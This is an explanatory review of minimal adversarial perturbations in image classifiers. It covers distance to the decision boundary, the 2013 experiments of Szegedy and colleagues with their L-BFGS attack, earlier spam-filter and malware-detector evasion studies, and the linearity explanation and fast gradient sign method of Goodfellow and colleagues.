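# Minimal adversarial perturbations: the Szegedy experiments, DeepFool and the measurement of distance to the decision boundary

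## What a minimal adversarial perturbation is

A minimal adversarial perturbation is the smallest change to an input that makes a classifier give it a different label. Its size is the distance from the input to the nearest point on the decision boundary, where the classifier switches labels, and researchers use this distance to measure robustness. If the distance is large, no small change can alter the label, whether it comes from noise or an attacker. If it is small, a small change in the right direction will alter the label, even when random noise of the same size almost never would. Most of the research has used image classifiers.

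### Images, scores and the boundary

A computer stores a greyscale image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel. Each image in MNIST, a standard test set of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and researchers usually scale the intensities to run from 0 to 1. Each image is then a vector x with 784 entries, or a point in 784-dimensional space. A small change to the image moves this point a short distance.

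A classifier takes the vector and returns one score per class (ten scores for ten digits), and the label is the class with the highest score. A neural network computes these scores through several layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the coefficients in those layers by lowering a loss, a number that is small when the correct class scores well above the others and large when it does not. It does this using the gradient, the list of slopes that gives how fast a quantity rises as each of its inputs rises. As a vector, the gradient points in the direction of steepest increase. Training uses the slopes with respect to the network's coefficients, while an attack, an algorithm that searches for an adversarial example, keeps the coefficients fixed and uses the slopes with respect to the pixels.

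A classifier's labels divide the space of images into regions. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) defines the decision boundary as the set of points where two classes tie for the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that it crosses that boundary, and the perturbation r is the changed input minus the original.

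We need a norm to compare the sizes of perturbations, and three are in common use. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes in all pixels, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change in any one pixel. Changing every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.1 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.1, an L2 norm of 2.8 and an L1 norm of 78.4, while changing one pixel by 1 gives a norm of 1 on all three. The first change is smaller than the second in L-infinity but larger in L2 and L1, so a perturbation is minimal only with respect to a particular norm.

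### The formal problem

Write k(x) for the label of x. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, define the robustness of a classifier at x as

Δ(x) = min ‖r‖₂ subject to k(x + r) ≠ k(x).

The size of a minimal adversarial perturbation is the L2 length of the shortest perturbation r that changes the label of an input x. Another norm can replace L2, and many papers also require x + r to be a valid image, with every pixel between 0 and 1. At the boundary itself, the scores tie and the label has not yet changed. The length of a successful perturbation can therefore be arbitrarily close to the boundary distance, but an attack has to go slightly past the boundary.

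The problem above is untargeted, since any wrong label will do. In the targeted version, the wrong label is chosen in advance. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first posed the problem for deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used the targeted form, which is to find the smallest r such that x + r receives the chosen label and stays within the pixel range. With ten digits, each image has nine targeted problems, and the untargeted distance is the smallest of the nine resulting distances. The global minimal perturbation is the smallest one over all directions and all other classes. Szegedy and colleagues noted that the minimiser may not be unique. If the two nearest points on the boundary are equally far from an input, the input has two minimal perturbations but one minimal distance.

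### A linear case with numbers

Take an input with just two entries, ignore the limits on pixel values, and let the sign of

f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10

decide between two classes. At the origin f equals −10. The boundary is the straight line where f = 0, so a perturbation has to raise f by 10. Each unit of x₁ contributes 3 and each unit of x₂ contributes 4, and the cheapest way to collect 10 depends on what the norm charges for.

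L1 measures the total change, so the smallest perturbation changes only x₂, which raises f by 4 per unit, more than x₁ does. The distance is 10/4 = 2.5. L-infinity measures only the largest single change, so both entries can move by the same amount without adding to the distance. Each unit of that shared change raises f by 7, and the distance is 10/7, about 1.43. Under L2 the best direction is that of the gradient, (3, 4), whose length is 5, so the distance is 10/5 = 2.

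| Perturbation | L1 size | L2 size | L-infinity size |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2.5) | **2.5** | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| (1.2, 1.6) | 2.8 | **2** | 1.6 |
| (10/7, 10/7) | 2.86 | 2.02 | **1.43** |

All three perturbations end on the line, and each is the smallest in only one norm. For any f(x) = w·x + b, the distance is |f(x)| divided by a norm of w. The divisor is the L2 norm of w for L2 distance, the L1 norm for L-infinity distance, and the largest absolute entry for L1 distance. The L2 perturbation is −f(x)w/‖w‖₂², which is perpendicular to the line.

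With more than two classes, there is one such boundary for each rival class, and the minimal perturbation reaches the nearest one. For linear scores, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compute its distance by dividing each rival's score gap by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors and taking the smallest result. The nearest boundary may not be the one with the second-highest-scoring class. Suppose the current class scores 5, a second class 4 and a third class 3. If the gap to the second closes at a rate of 1 per unit of distance and the gap to the third at a rate of 4, the boundary with the second class is at distance 1 and the boundary with the third is at distance 0.5.

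### Curved boundaries and local minima

Neural networks are not linear, and their decision boundaries curve. On a smooth boundary, a minimal L2 perturbation r must still meet two conditions, which Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues use to test attacks. The endpoint x + r must lie on the boundary, and r must be perpendicular to the boundary there. If the endpoint lay beyond the boundary, a shorter r would still reach it. If r met the boundary at a slant, sliding the endpoint along the boundary towards x would shorten r.

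A perturbation can meet both conditions without being minimal. If the boundary is a circle of radius 3 around the origin and the input is the point (1, 0), the nearest boundary point is (3, 0), at distance 2. The line from the input to (−3, 0) also meets the circle at a right angle, but (−3, 0) is the farthest boundary point, at distance 4. The conditions identify points where the distance from the input has zero rate of change along the boundary, and these can be maxima as well as minima.

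The distance may also have several local minima. A local minimum is a boundary point closer to x than all boundary points around it; the global minimum is the closest of all. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) gives the example of a small network with two inputs and two classes whose boundary is the hyperbola 8x₁² + 2x₁x₂ − 3x₂² + 6x₁ + 2x₂ = 0. For the input (−2, 0), three points on the curve satisfy both conditions. Solving the paper's equations gives distances of about 1.23, 1.26 and 1.96 for these points. The first is the global minimum. The second is not a minimum, because the distance along the curve levels off there and then continues to change in the same direction. The third is a local minimum, the closest point on the other branch of the hyperbola. An attack that settled there would overstate the distance by about 60 per cent,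 and this excess over the global minimum is the attack's quality gap.

Other inputs to the same network have two or four such points. The number of candidates grows quickly with the size of the network. With four inputs, four hidden units and cubic activations, Alexandr and colleagues count 45 solutions to the equations, though some involve complex numbers and correspond to no actual input. Gradient-based attacks use only the local slope, so they can't determine whether another part of the boundary is closer. There is unlikely to be a fast method that always can, because Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved a closely related decision problem NP-complete for a common type of network.

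The perpendicularity test applies only to the L2 norm. In the linear example, the L-infinity solution (10/7, 10/7) is minimal but not perpendicular to the line. The test also assumes a smooth boundary, but many networks have boundaries made of flat pieces that meet at corners, and the test can fail when the minimum is at a corner. It can also fail when the minimum is at a point where a pixel has reached 0 or 1 and can go no further.

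### Upper and lower bounds

Any successful attack, however crude, gives an upper bound on the minimal distance. If an attack finds a perturbation of length 0.5 that changes the label, the minimal distance is at most 0.5. A failed attack does not establish a lower bound. When an attack finds no adversarial example within 0.5, the classifier may be robust at that distance, or the search may have missed an example that exists.

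A lower bound needs a proof that no perturbation up to some size changes the label. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, derive one from the steepness of the scores. If the current class leads a rival by 10, and the lead can shrink by at most 5 per unit of distance, then the rival is at least 2 away. This maximum rate of change is called a Lipschitz constant. The bound is the smallest such distance across all rivals. For linear scores, the rate is the same everywhere and the bound is exact. For a network, the proof must use the steepest slope anywhere in the neighbourhood. If that slope were 20, the bound would drop to 0.5, even if the boundary were 2 away.

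Computing the steepest slope was infeasible for a large network, so Weng and colleagues estimated it from gradients at randomly sampled points. The resulting score, CLEVER, is an estimate of a lower bound, not a guaranteed one. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) showed that the score can exceed the true distance when a network's gradients are misleading. A correct proof does guarantee a lower bound, but only for the specific images it covers, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019).

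The two kinds of bound can be far apart. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compared them on ten MNIST images, in L-infinity. For networks with ordinary or adversarial training (training on adversarial examples made against the network), the proven lower bounds were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the upper bounds from a standard attack. The factor fell below 1.5 only for networks trained with provable bounds in mind. Ten images is a very small sample, but the difficulty is general. The true distance lies somewhere between the bounds, and we cannot tell from the gap alone whether the attack was weak or the proof was loose.

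### From distances to robust accuracy

Many attacks are fixed-budget attacks, which try to make the loss as high as possible using perturbations no larger than a chosen size ε, the budget. The best-known example is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps in a direction that raises the loss and moves the input back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside. A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. *AttackBench* (2024) describes this as the harder task, because the attack must both find an adversarial example and reduce the size of its perturbation.

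Maximising the loss within a distance limit and searching directly for the boundary can give very different distances for the same image. In one case from *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019), the first method produced an adversarial image 0.494 away from the original, while the second found a boundary point at 0.178. The first method worked as designed, because its objective does not reward staying close to the original. Reading 0.494 as the distance to the boundary would overestimate it by a factor of at least 2.8.

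What fixed-budget attacks do estimate is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under every perturbation up to size ε. Minimal distances give the same quantity for all budgets at once. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write it as

robust accuracy at ε = share of inputs whose minimal distance is greater than ε,

where an input that the classifier gets wrong from the start has distance 0. Take ten images with minimal distances 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1 and 2.0. To find the robust accuracy at a budget of 0.25, count the distances above 0.25. There are six, so it is 60 per cent. Now suppose an attack overstates every distance by half.

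| Budget ε | True robust accuracy | Estimate from the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 50% |
| 1.0 | 20% | 30% |

The estimate of robust accuracy is never too low, because an attack's distances are upper bounds, and overstating a distance can only make a vulnerable image count as robust. The size of the error depends on how many images have a true distance just below the budget ε. Overstating distances by 50 per cent raises the estimate by twenty percentage points at ε = 0.25 and by ten at ε = 1.

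Carlini and colleagues list the average or median minimal distance as another common definition of robustness. For the ten images above, the mean is 0.56 and the median 0.35, and they differ largely because of the one image at 2.0. A single average therefore leaves out much of the information about the distances, as does robust accuracy at a single budget. If one classifier is more robust to very small perturbations and another to larger ones, their robust-accuracy curves cross, and which looks stronger depends on ε. This happens often in practice. When Scionis and colleagues moved the budget away from the value that a standard leaderboard uses, 17 defended classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, shifted by at least five places in the L2 ranking.

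## The 2013 experiments of Szegedy and colleagues

Szegedy and colleagues posted *Intriguing properties of neural networks* online in December 2013 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2014. They showed that changes too small to notice could make image-recognition networks give the wrong label, and they named the changed images adversarial examples. Other researchers had been fooling classifiers on purpose for about ten years by then, and some had already looked for the smallest change that would work.

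### Spam filters and malware detectors

The early targets were spam filters. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer, with a cost for each change the spammer makes to a message. Their filter gave each word a score, positive if the word was typical of spam and negative if it was typical of legitimate mail, and blocked a message when the sum of its scores exceeded a threshold. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the sum below the threshold. Dalvi and colleagues called the resulting message the "minimum cost camouflage". It is the nearest adversarial example when distance is measured by the total cost of the changes instead of by a norm.

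Finding the smallest change that gets a spam message past the filter is NP-hard in general, but it is easy when every added word counts equally, because the spammer can add the most legitimate-looking words first. In a test with 481 spam messages, the filter missed between 94 and 165 before the attack, depending on the penalty set for blocking legitimate mail. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481.

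Dalvi's spammer knew exactly how the filter worked. Lowd and Meek dropped that assumption in *Adversarial Learning* (2005). Their attacker could only send messages and see which ones got through, and had to find one that got through at close to the "minimal adversarial cost". For a linear filter with continuous inputs, they proved that an attacker can get as close to the minimum as desired with a manageable number of queries. The best attack changes only the input with the most weight per unit of cost, as the smallest L1 perturbation of a linear classifier does. If each input only records whether a word is present, their method guarantees a cost of at most twice the minimum.

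Lowd and Meek also measured how close their attacks came to the minimum in practice, eight years before anyone looked for minimal perturbations of deep networks. They trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages, and because the filters were linear, they could compute the true minimum for comparison. The median attack exceeded the minimum by 10 to 17 per cent, depending on the filter and the word list, and the worst exceeded it by 50 per cent. These figures exclude the runs in which the attack never started, 16 per cent for one filter and 28 per cent for the other.

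Attacks on non-linear classifiers came next. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used the gradient of the classifier's score to move an input towards the wrong class, within a maximum distance. They chose this fixed-budget attack over one that stops just past the boundary, because a defender could block the latter by moving the threshold slightly.

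Biggio and colleagues mainly tested their attack on a detector that looked for malicious PDF files by counting keywords. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF, but removing them may corrupt the file. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was enough to get nearly every malicious file past a linear classifier. The attack worked almost as well when they computed it on a substitute classifier that they had trained on only 100 files.

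Neural networks seemed much more robust in these tests, but Biggio and colleagues suspected that the attack was at fault. The networks' scores were almost flat around many of the malicious files, so the gradient gave no useful direction and the search stopped early. Researchers would now call this problem gradient masking. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the search towards legitimate files, far more attacks succeeded.

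### What was new in 2013

Biggio and Roli (2017) write in *Wild Patterns* that Szegedy's group wanted to understand what networks had learned, rather than study security, so it looked for the smallest changes to an image that would change its label. The group expected the object or the background to change visibly, but the changes were almost invisible.

According to *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018), this small size separates adversarial examples from the earlier work, in which a spammer might alter every character of an email. Biggio and Roli object to histories that start the field in 2014, and they claim that their own 2013 paper was the first to show adversarial examples on MNIST against non-linear classifiers. But the only digit example in that paper, a 3 that becomes a 7, attacks a linear classifier. They have a stronger claim to have shown earlier that attacks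 computed on one classifier can work on another, since the PDF experiment showed this.

The first half of Szegedy and colleagues' paper is about how to interpret a network's units, a separate topic from adversarial perturbations. Researchers used to interpret a single unit by collecting the images that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. Szegedy and colleagues did the same with random combinations of units, found themes that looked just as clear, and concluded that the meaning lies in a layer's activations as a whole.

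### The L-BFGS attack

The attack addresses the targeted problem, in which x + r must receive a chosen wrong label l. The label is awkward to work with directly. It stays constant almost everywhere and then jumps, so it has no useful slope. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition on the label with a penalty:

minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l), with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

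The loss is small when the network is confident in the wrong label l. The constant c sets the weight given to the perturbation's length. A very high c leaves the image almost unchanged, so the label stays the same, while a very low c moves the image well past the boundary to make the network more confident in l. The attack therefore has to try different values of c and run a new optimisation for each one.

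The linear classifier f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10 illustrates this. The input is again the origin, at distance 2 from the boundary, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−f)), a common choice for two classes. The best r points along the gradient (3, 4), so only its length t is unknown. At length t, f equals 5t − 10, and the attack minimises ct + log(1 + e^(10 − 5t)). Setting the slope to zero gives t = 2 + ln(5/c − 1)/5.

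| c | Length of r | f at the endpoint | Label changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.92 | −0.41 | no |
| 2.4 | 2.02 | 0.08 | yes |
| 1 | 2.28 | 1.39 | yes |
| 0.5 | 2.44 | 2.20 | yes |

The largest c that still changes the label, just under 2.5 in this case, gives the smallest successful perturbation. Szegedy and colleagues describe searching for the minimum c, but that looks like a mistake, because c multiplies the perturbation's length.

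For each c they used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm. It uses the gradients from its last few steps to estimate how the slope is changing, so it can take better steps than plain gradient descent. Their version also keeps each variable within set limits, here those on pixel values.

Szegedy and colleagues note that this method would be exact if the loss were convex. Any local minimum of a convex (bowl-shaped) function is also its global minimum, so L-BFGS reaches it from any starting point. The resulting r is the shortest that makes the loss that low, because a shorter r with the same loss would have a lower total. With two classes, the label changes exactly when the loss falls below log 2, so the shortest r that lowers the loss to log 2 is the minimal perturbation. With ten classes, that conclusion is not quite right even for a linear classifier, because the loss at the boundary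 also depends on the scores of the other eight classes.

The loss of a neural network is not convex in the pixels, so L-BFGS can settle in a local minimum, and it may settle in different ones for different values of c. The "minimum distortion" of Szegedy and colleagues is therefore an upper bound on the minimal distance. DeepFool later found shorter perturbations than L-BFGS on several networks.

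### Distances on MNIST

Szegedy and colleagues attacked six classifiers of handwritten digits. Three were linear and differed only in weight decay, a training penalty that keeps the coefficients small. Two were neural networks with two hidden layers each, with 100 units per layer in one network and 200 in the other. The sixth was a linear classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input.

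Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel, √(Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²/784). Multiplying by 28, the square root of 784, converts it to L2 distance. The table gives the average distortion at which each classifier got every training image wrong.

| Classifier | Test error | Average distortion | As L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight decay 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
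| Linear, weight decay 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| Linear, weight decay 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Network, 100 units per layer | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Network, 200 units per layer | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Autoencoder and linear classifier | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

Random noise did far less damage than adversarial perturbations even when it was larger, so the direction of a perturbation matters much more than its size. When Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the same images, a larger change than the adversarial perturbations, neither of the two networks made an error. At 0.3, about five times the adversarial distortion, they misclassified 5 and 4.3 per cent of the images. In another test, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable but caused errors on only about half of them.

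The linear classifier with the lightest weight decay was about as easy to fool as the two networks, with a distance of 0.062 against 0.058 and 0.065. Depth therefore can't be the whole reason for such small distances, and later researchers looked for an explanation in linearity. Heavier weight decay increased the distance, but it also produced many more errors on unmodified digits, and the classifier that was hardest to fool had the highest error rate.

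These are averages, and Szegedy and colleagues don't report how much the distances vary from one digit to another or how they chose the wrong label for each digit. If they took one label rather than trying all nine, the distances overstate the untargeted minimum even if L-BFGS found the smallest perturbation for that label.

### Photographs

The result that drew the most attention was on AlexNet, then a leading network for recognising objects in photographs. The average distortion for 64 images was 0.006508. If pixel values again run from 0 to 1, that is less than two of the 255 steps in which a computer usually stores brightness. The paper prints some of these images, picked at random, next to the originals. AlexNet labelled every changed image an ostrich, though each looks the same as its original to a human reader.

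AlexNet's distortion of 0.0065 is about a tenth of the MNIST figures, but the perturbation that crosses its boundary is longer in L2. AlexNet takes colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, so this distortion gives an L2 length of about 2.5, compared with 1.6 and 1.8 for the two MNIST networks. The perturbation is harder to see because it is spread over many more pixels.

Szegedy and colleagues also attacked QuocNet, a network with about a billion coefficients, trained on 10 million unlabelled YouTube images. They trained a car detector on top of it and then changed pictures of cars so that the detector no longer recognised them. They report that, on all the networks they studied, they always managed to find an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original.

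### Transfer to other networks

Szegedy and colleagues showed each classifier the adversarial images they had made for the others, to test whether an image worked only on the network it was made for. Networks with different starting values or training images end up with different coefficients, so the errors might have been accidents of one training run.

Perturbations made for the network with 200 units per layer fooled the one with 100 units on 20.3 per cent of images, but the rate in the opposite direction was only 6.6 per cent. The most transferable perturbations came from the linear classifier with the heaviest weight decay. They fooled both networks on almost half of the images, but they were also more than twice as large as the networks' own. Perturbations from the linear classifier with the lightest weight decay were about the same size as the networks' own and fooled them on only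 2 and 3.9 per cent of images. Much of the variation in transfer therefore seems to come from size, but not all of it, since noise of size 0.1 had fooled neither network.

In a second experiment, Szegedy and colleagues also varied the training data, splitting the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on the first half, and network C, which had the same layer sizes as A, on the second. They then perturbed images from the test set. Each network had an error rate of about 2 per cent on the unperturbed test set.

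| Perturbation | Size | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made for A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Made for B | 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Made for C | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Made for A, enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Made for B, enlarged | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Made for C, enlarged | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
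| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At their original size, the perturbations barely transferred between the two halves of the data. Those made for A and B raised C's error from about 2 per cent to between 5 and 6 per cent. Enlarging them to 0.1, an increase of about two thirds (the paper says 40 per cent), raised C's error to 43 and 22 per cent respectively. Noise of the same size had almost no effect.

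The likely reason is that these perturbations were as small as L-BFGS could make them. Each one ends just past the boundary of one network, so if a second network's boundary is even slightly farther away in that direction, the perturbation doesn't reach it. The low rates at the original size therefore understate how similar the boundaries are, and an attacker who wants to fool an unknown network should not use a minimal perturbation. Biggio and Roli argue similarly about security in general that minimal perturbations are good for measuring a classifier's sensitivity, but a real attacker would perturb the input as much as allowed to make the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong answer.

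The experiment used only three networks, and the rates varied a lot between them. Perturbations made for A fooled B four times as often as perturbations made for B fooled A, although both networks were trained on the same images. The experiment shows that networks with no training images in common can share adversarial examples, but the exact percentages may depend heavily on these particular networks.

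### Training on adversarial examples

If networks share these errors, correcting them might improve a network in general. Researchers already commonly added randomly distorted images to the training data, but Szegedy and colleagues considered this inefficient because random distortions rarely change an image in the directions in which a network is weak. They proposed adding adversarial examples instead, and to keep replacing them as the network changed.

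They tried this on a digit-recognition network with two hidden layers of 100 units. Its test error fell below 1.2 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent for weight decay alone and about 1.3 per cent for dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The improvement appeared only when they also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers and trained the layers above on them. Perturbing the higher layers seemed to help more than perturbing the pixels.

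This is an early form of adversarial training, but Szegedy and colleagues wanted to reduce errors on ordinary digits, and they report only ordinary test error. They did not measure whether the boundary had moved farther from the images, so the experiment does not show whether the retrained network was any harder to fool.

### Bounds on each layer

The second half of the paper also contains a first attempt at a lower bound. Szegedy and colleagues asked how much each layer of a network can amplify a small change. For layer k they define a constant L_k such that

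‖φ_k(x) − φ_k(x + r)‖ ≤ L_k‖r‖ for all x and r,

where φ_k(x) is the layer's output for input x. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds constants and replaces any negative result with zero. Adding constants does not affect the distance between two vectors, and replacing negatives with zero can't increase it. L_k is therefore at most the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, its largest singular value. Multiplying the factors for all layers gives a bound for the whole network.

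AlexNet's eight main layers can enlarge a change in their input by factors of at most 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4, so the first layer alone can almost triple it. The product of all eight factors is about 790,000, ignoring the layers in between that rescale activations. If the correct class scores 10 higher than every other class, this bound guarantees only that the decision boundary is at least about 0.00001 away, which is useless when the upper bound from L-BFGS is about 2.5.

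The product is so large because it combines the worst case at every layer, as if the output each layer stretches most were also the input the next layer stretches most. Szegedy and colleagues note that large bounds do not prove that adversarial examples exist, but that small enough bounds would rule them out. They suggest penalising the bounds during training.

### The "pockets" hypothesis

Szegedy and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why a network can label new images so well and still fail on images that look identical to them. Adversarial examples may lie in low-probability "pockets" of the input space, which random sampling would almost never find. They compare these examples to the rational numbers. A number picked at random from an interval is almost certainly irrational, yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every point. Similarly, adversarial examples might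 be so rare that they never turn up in a test set, and still lie close to virtually every image in it. Szegedy and colleagues admit that they do not know how often adversarial examples occur.

Szegedy and colleagues used L-BFGS to find an adversarial example close to every image they tried, while random noise of similar size almost never produced one. These results do not show what shape the region of wrongly labelled images has. It could be a small pocket surrounded by correctly labelled images, or it could be everything on the far side of a nearby boundary that is almost flat. Random noise would rarely reach either, and a search for the smallest perturbation stops as soon as it crosses the boundary, so it reveals little about what lies beyond.

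The paper itself contains evidence against small pockets. The linear classifiers also had adversarial examples close by and made almost no additional errors under noise of size 0.1. Their boundaries are flat, so the region beyond them is not a pocket. After Szegedy and colleagues lengthened the networks' perturbations by two thirds, networks A, B and C still got 100 per cent of their own adversarial examples wrong. If the pockets were very thin, some of these longer perturbations should have come out on the other side.

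The comparison of adversarial examples with rational numbers also can't be literally true. A network's scores change continuously, so if the correct class has the highest score at some image, it also has the highest score at every image within some small distance. No adversarial example lies within that distance, whereas there are rational numbers within any distance of any point. The experiments do support the claims that the boundary is close to nearly every image and that few directions reach it within a short distance.

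### Later standing

By the end of 2017, according to Biggio and Roli, researchers had posted more than 150 papers on the subject within two years. For its first Test of Time awards, ICLR (2024) considered papers from its 2013 and 2014 conferences. Szegedy's paper was runner-up to *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, which introduced a widely used type of generative model (AIhub, *Congratulations to the ICLR2024 test of time and outstanding paper award winners*, 2024). In 2026, Scionis and colleagues were still ranking image classifiers, including ones designed to resist attack, by how small a perturbation it takes to fool them.

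## Linearity and dimension as explanations of the fragility

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that neural networks are easy to fool because they behave too much like linear classifiers. The earlier "pockets" hypothesis had attributed this weakness to strong non-linearity. Their argument also accounted for why a linear classifier was about as easy to fool as the networks in the 2013 experiments, which the pockets hypothesis had left unexplained.

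### Many small changes that add up

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. A perturbation r therefore changes the score w·x by w·r, the sum of the products wᵢrᵢ. If no pixel may change by more than ε, each product is largest when rᵢ is ε with the sign of wᵢ, and it then contributes ε|wᵢ|. The total shift is

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁,

or εmn for n pixels with an average absolute weight of m. Every extra pixel adds to the shift, while the L-infinity size of the perturbation stays at ε.

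The table compares an MNIST digit with a photograph at AlexNet's input size, assuming that every weight is 0.1 or −0.1, ε is 0.01, and the correct class leads by 10.

| Number of inputs | Worst-case shift | Typical shift from random signs | ε needed to close the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.78 | 0.028 | 0.13 |
| 150,528 | 150.5 | 0.39 | 0.00066 |

For the photograph, the necessary change is about a sixth of a brightness step on a scale of 255 steps. Goodfellow and colleagues consider it irrational for a classifier to react to changes finer than the image format can record, but a linear classifier with enough inputs will do so. Random changes of the same size have little effect because most of them cancel, and the shift they cause typically grows only with the square root of n.

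### The fast gradient sign method

Neural networks are not linear, but many of them are close to it by design, because near-linear networks are easier to train. If a network is nearly linear around an image, an attacker can treat the loss as linear too and take the worst-case step for that linear function:

r = ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels).

The fast gradient sign method, named by Goodfellow and colleagues, moves every pixel with a non-zero slope by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss. It needs one gradient, whereas L-BFGS needs a series of optimisations. For f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10 and an input at the origin, the method increases both entries by ε and reaches the boundary at ε = 10/7, which is the minimal L-infinity distance.

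| Classifier | Images | ε | Error on perturbed images | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (softmax) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several linear functions. The CIFAR-10 images had been rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so ε = 0.1 is not a tenth of the pixel range for those images.

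Goodfellow and colleagues wanted to test their hypothesis and to produce adversarial examples quickly enough for training, not to find the smallest perturbation. The fast gradient sign method is a fixed-budget attack that applies the full ε to every image, including those that a far smaller change would have pushed over the boundary. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.25 gives an L2 length of 7, about four times the 1.6 to 1.8 found with L-BFGS on the 2013 networks. Repeating the attack with smaller values of ε would give a tighter upper bound on the distance to the boundary, but the direction would still come from the gradient at the original image, and on a curved boundary that direction may not lead to the nearest point.

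The method made adversarial training practical. Training a maxout network on examples it generated cut the network's error on such examples from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training on random changes of ±ε left the error at 86.2 per cent, as expected if random changes mostly cancel. But Goodfellow and colleagues tested the trained network with the same one-step attack, so we cannot infer from the improvement how far its decision boundary had moved.

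They also tracked a network's scores as they varied ε for a single digit. The scores rose and fell in nearly straight lines, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets. A radial basis function (RBF) network, a strongly non-linear classifier that responds only near certain points, was somewhat more robust. At ε = 0.25 it misclassified 55.4 per cent of the digits, but its average confidence in those errors was only 1.2 per cent.

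Linearity might also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, if networks trained on one task all come to resemble the same linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples for a maxout network and tested them on a linear classifier and an RBF network. On examples that both the maxout network and the linear classifier got wrong, the two gave the same wrong label 84.6 per cent of the time. For the maxout and RBF networks, the figure was 54.3 per cent. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that linear behaviour accounts for a significant share of the mistakes the models have in common, though not all of them.

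### Random noise against the worst case

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how much longer a random perturbation has to be than a minimal one. For a linear classifier f(x) = w·x + b, moving a distance t along a random unit vector v changes the score by t(w·v). The boundary therefore lies at a distance of |f(x)|/|w·v| in that direction, compared with a minimum of |f(x)|/‖w‖₂. In d dimensions, v typically has a component of only about 1/√d along w, so the random distance is about √d times the minimal one, or 28 times for an MNIST digit and 388 times for an AlexNet photograph.

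Fawzi and colleagues also cover the cases in between, where an attacker looks for the smallest adversarial perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions. That perturbation is about √(d/m) times the size of the unrestricted minimum. An attacker restricted to one per cent of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only about ten times the minimum, which may still be invisible in a photograph.

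For non-linear classifiers, the result holds only when the boundary is nearly flat. Random noise must cover about √d times the minimal distance r to reach the boundary, and over that distance a boundary with radius of curvature R bends away from its tangent by about dr²/2R. The linear estimate is accurate only if this deviation is small compared with r, so R must be many times larger than dr. Fawzi and colleagues could not measure the curvature directly in so many dimensions, so they plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundary. These looked almost flat except where the boundaries of two rival classes met.

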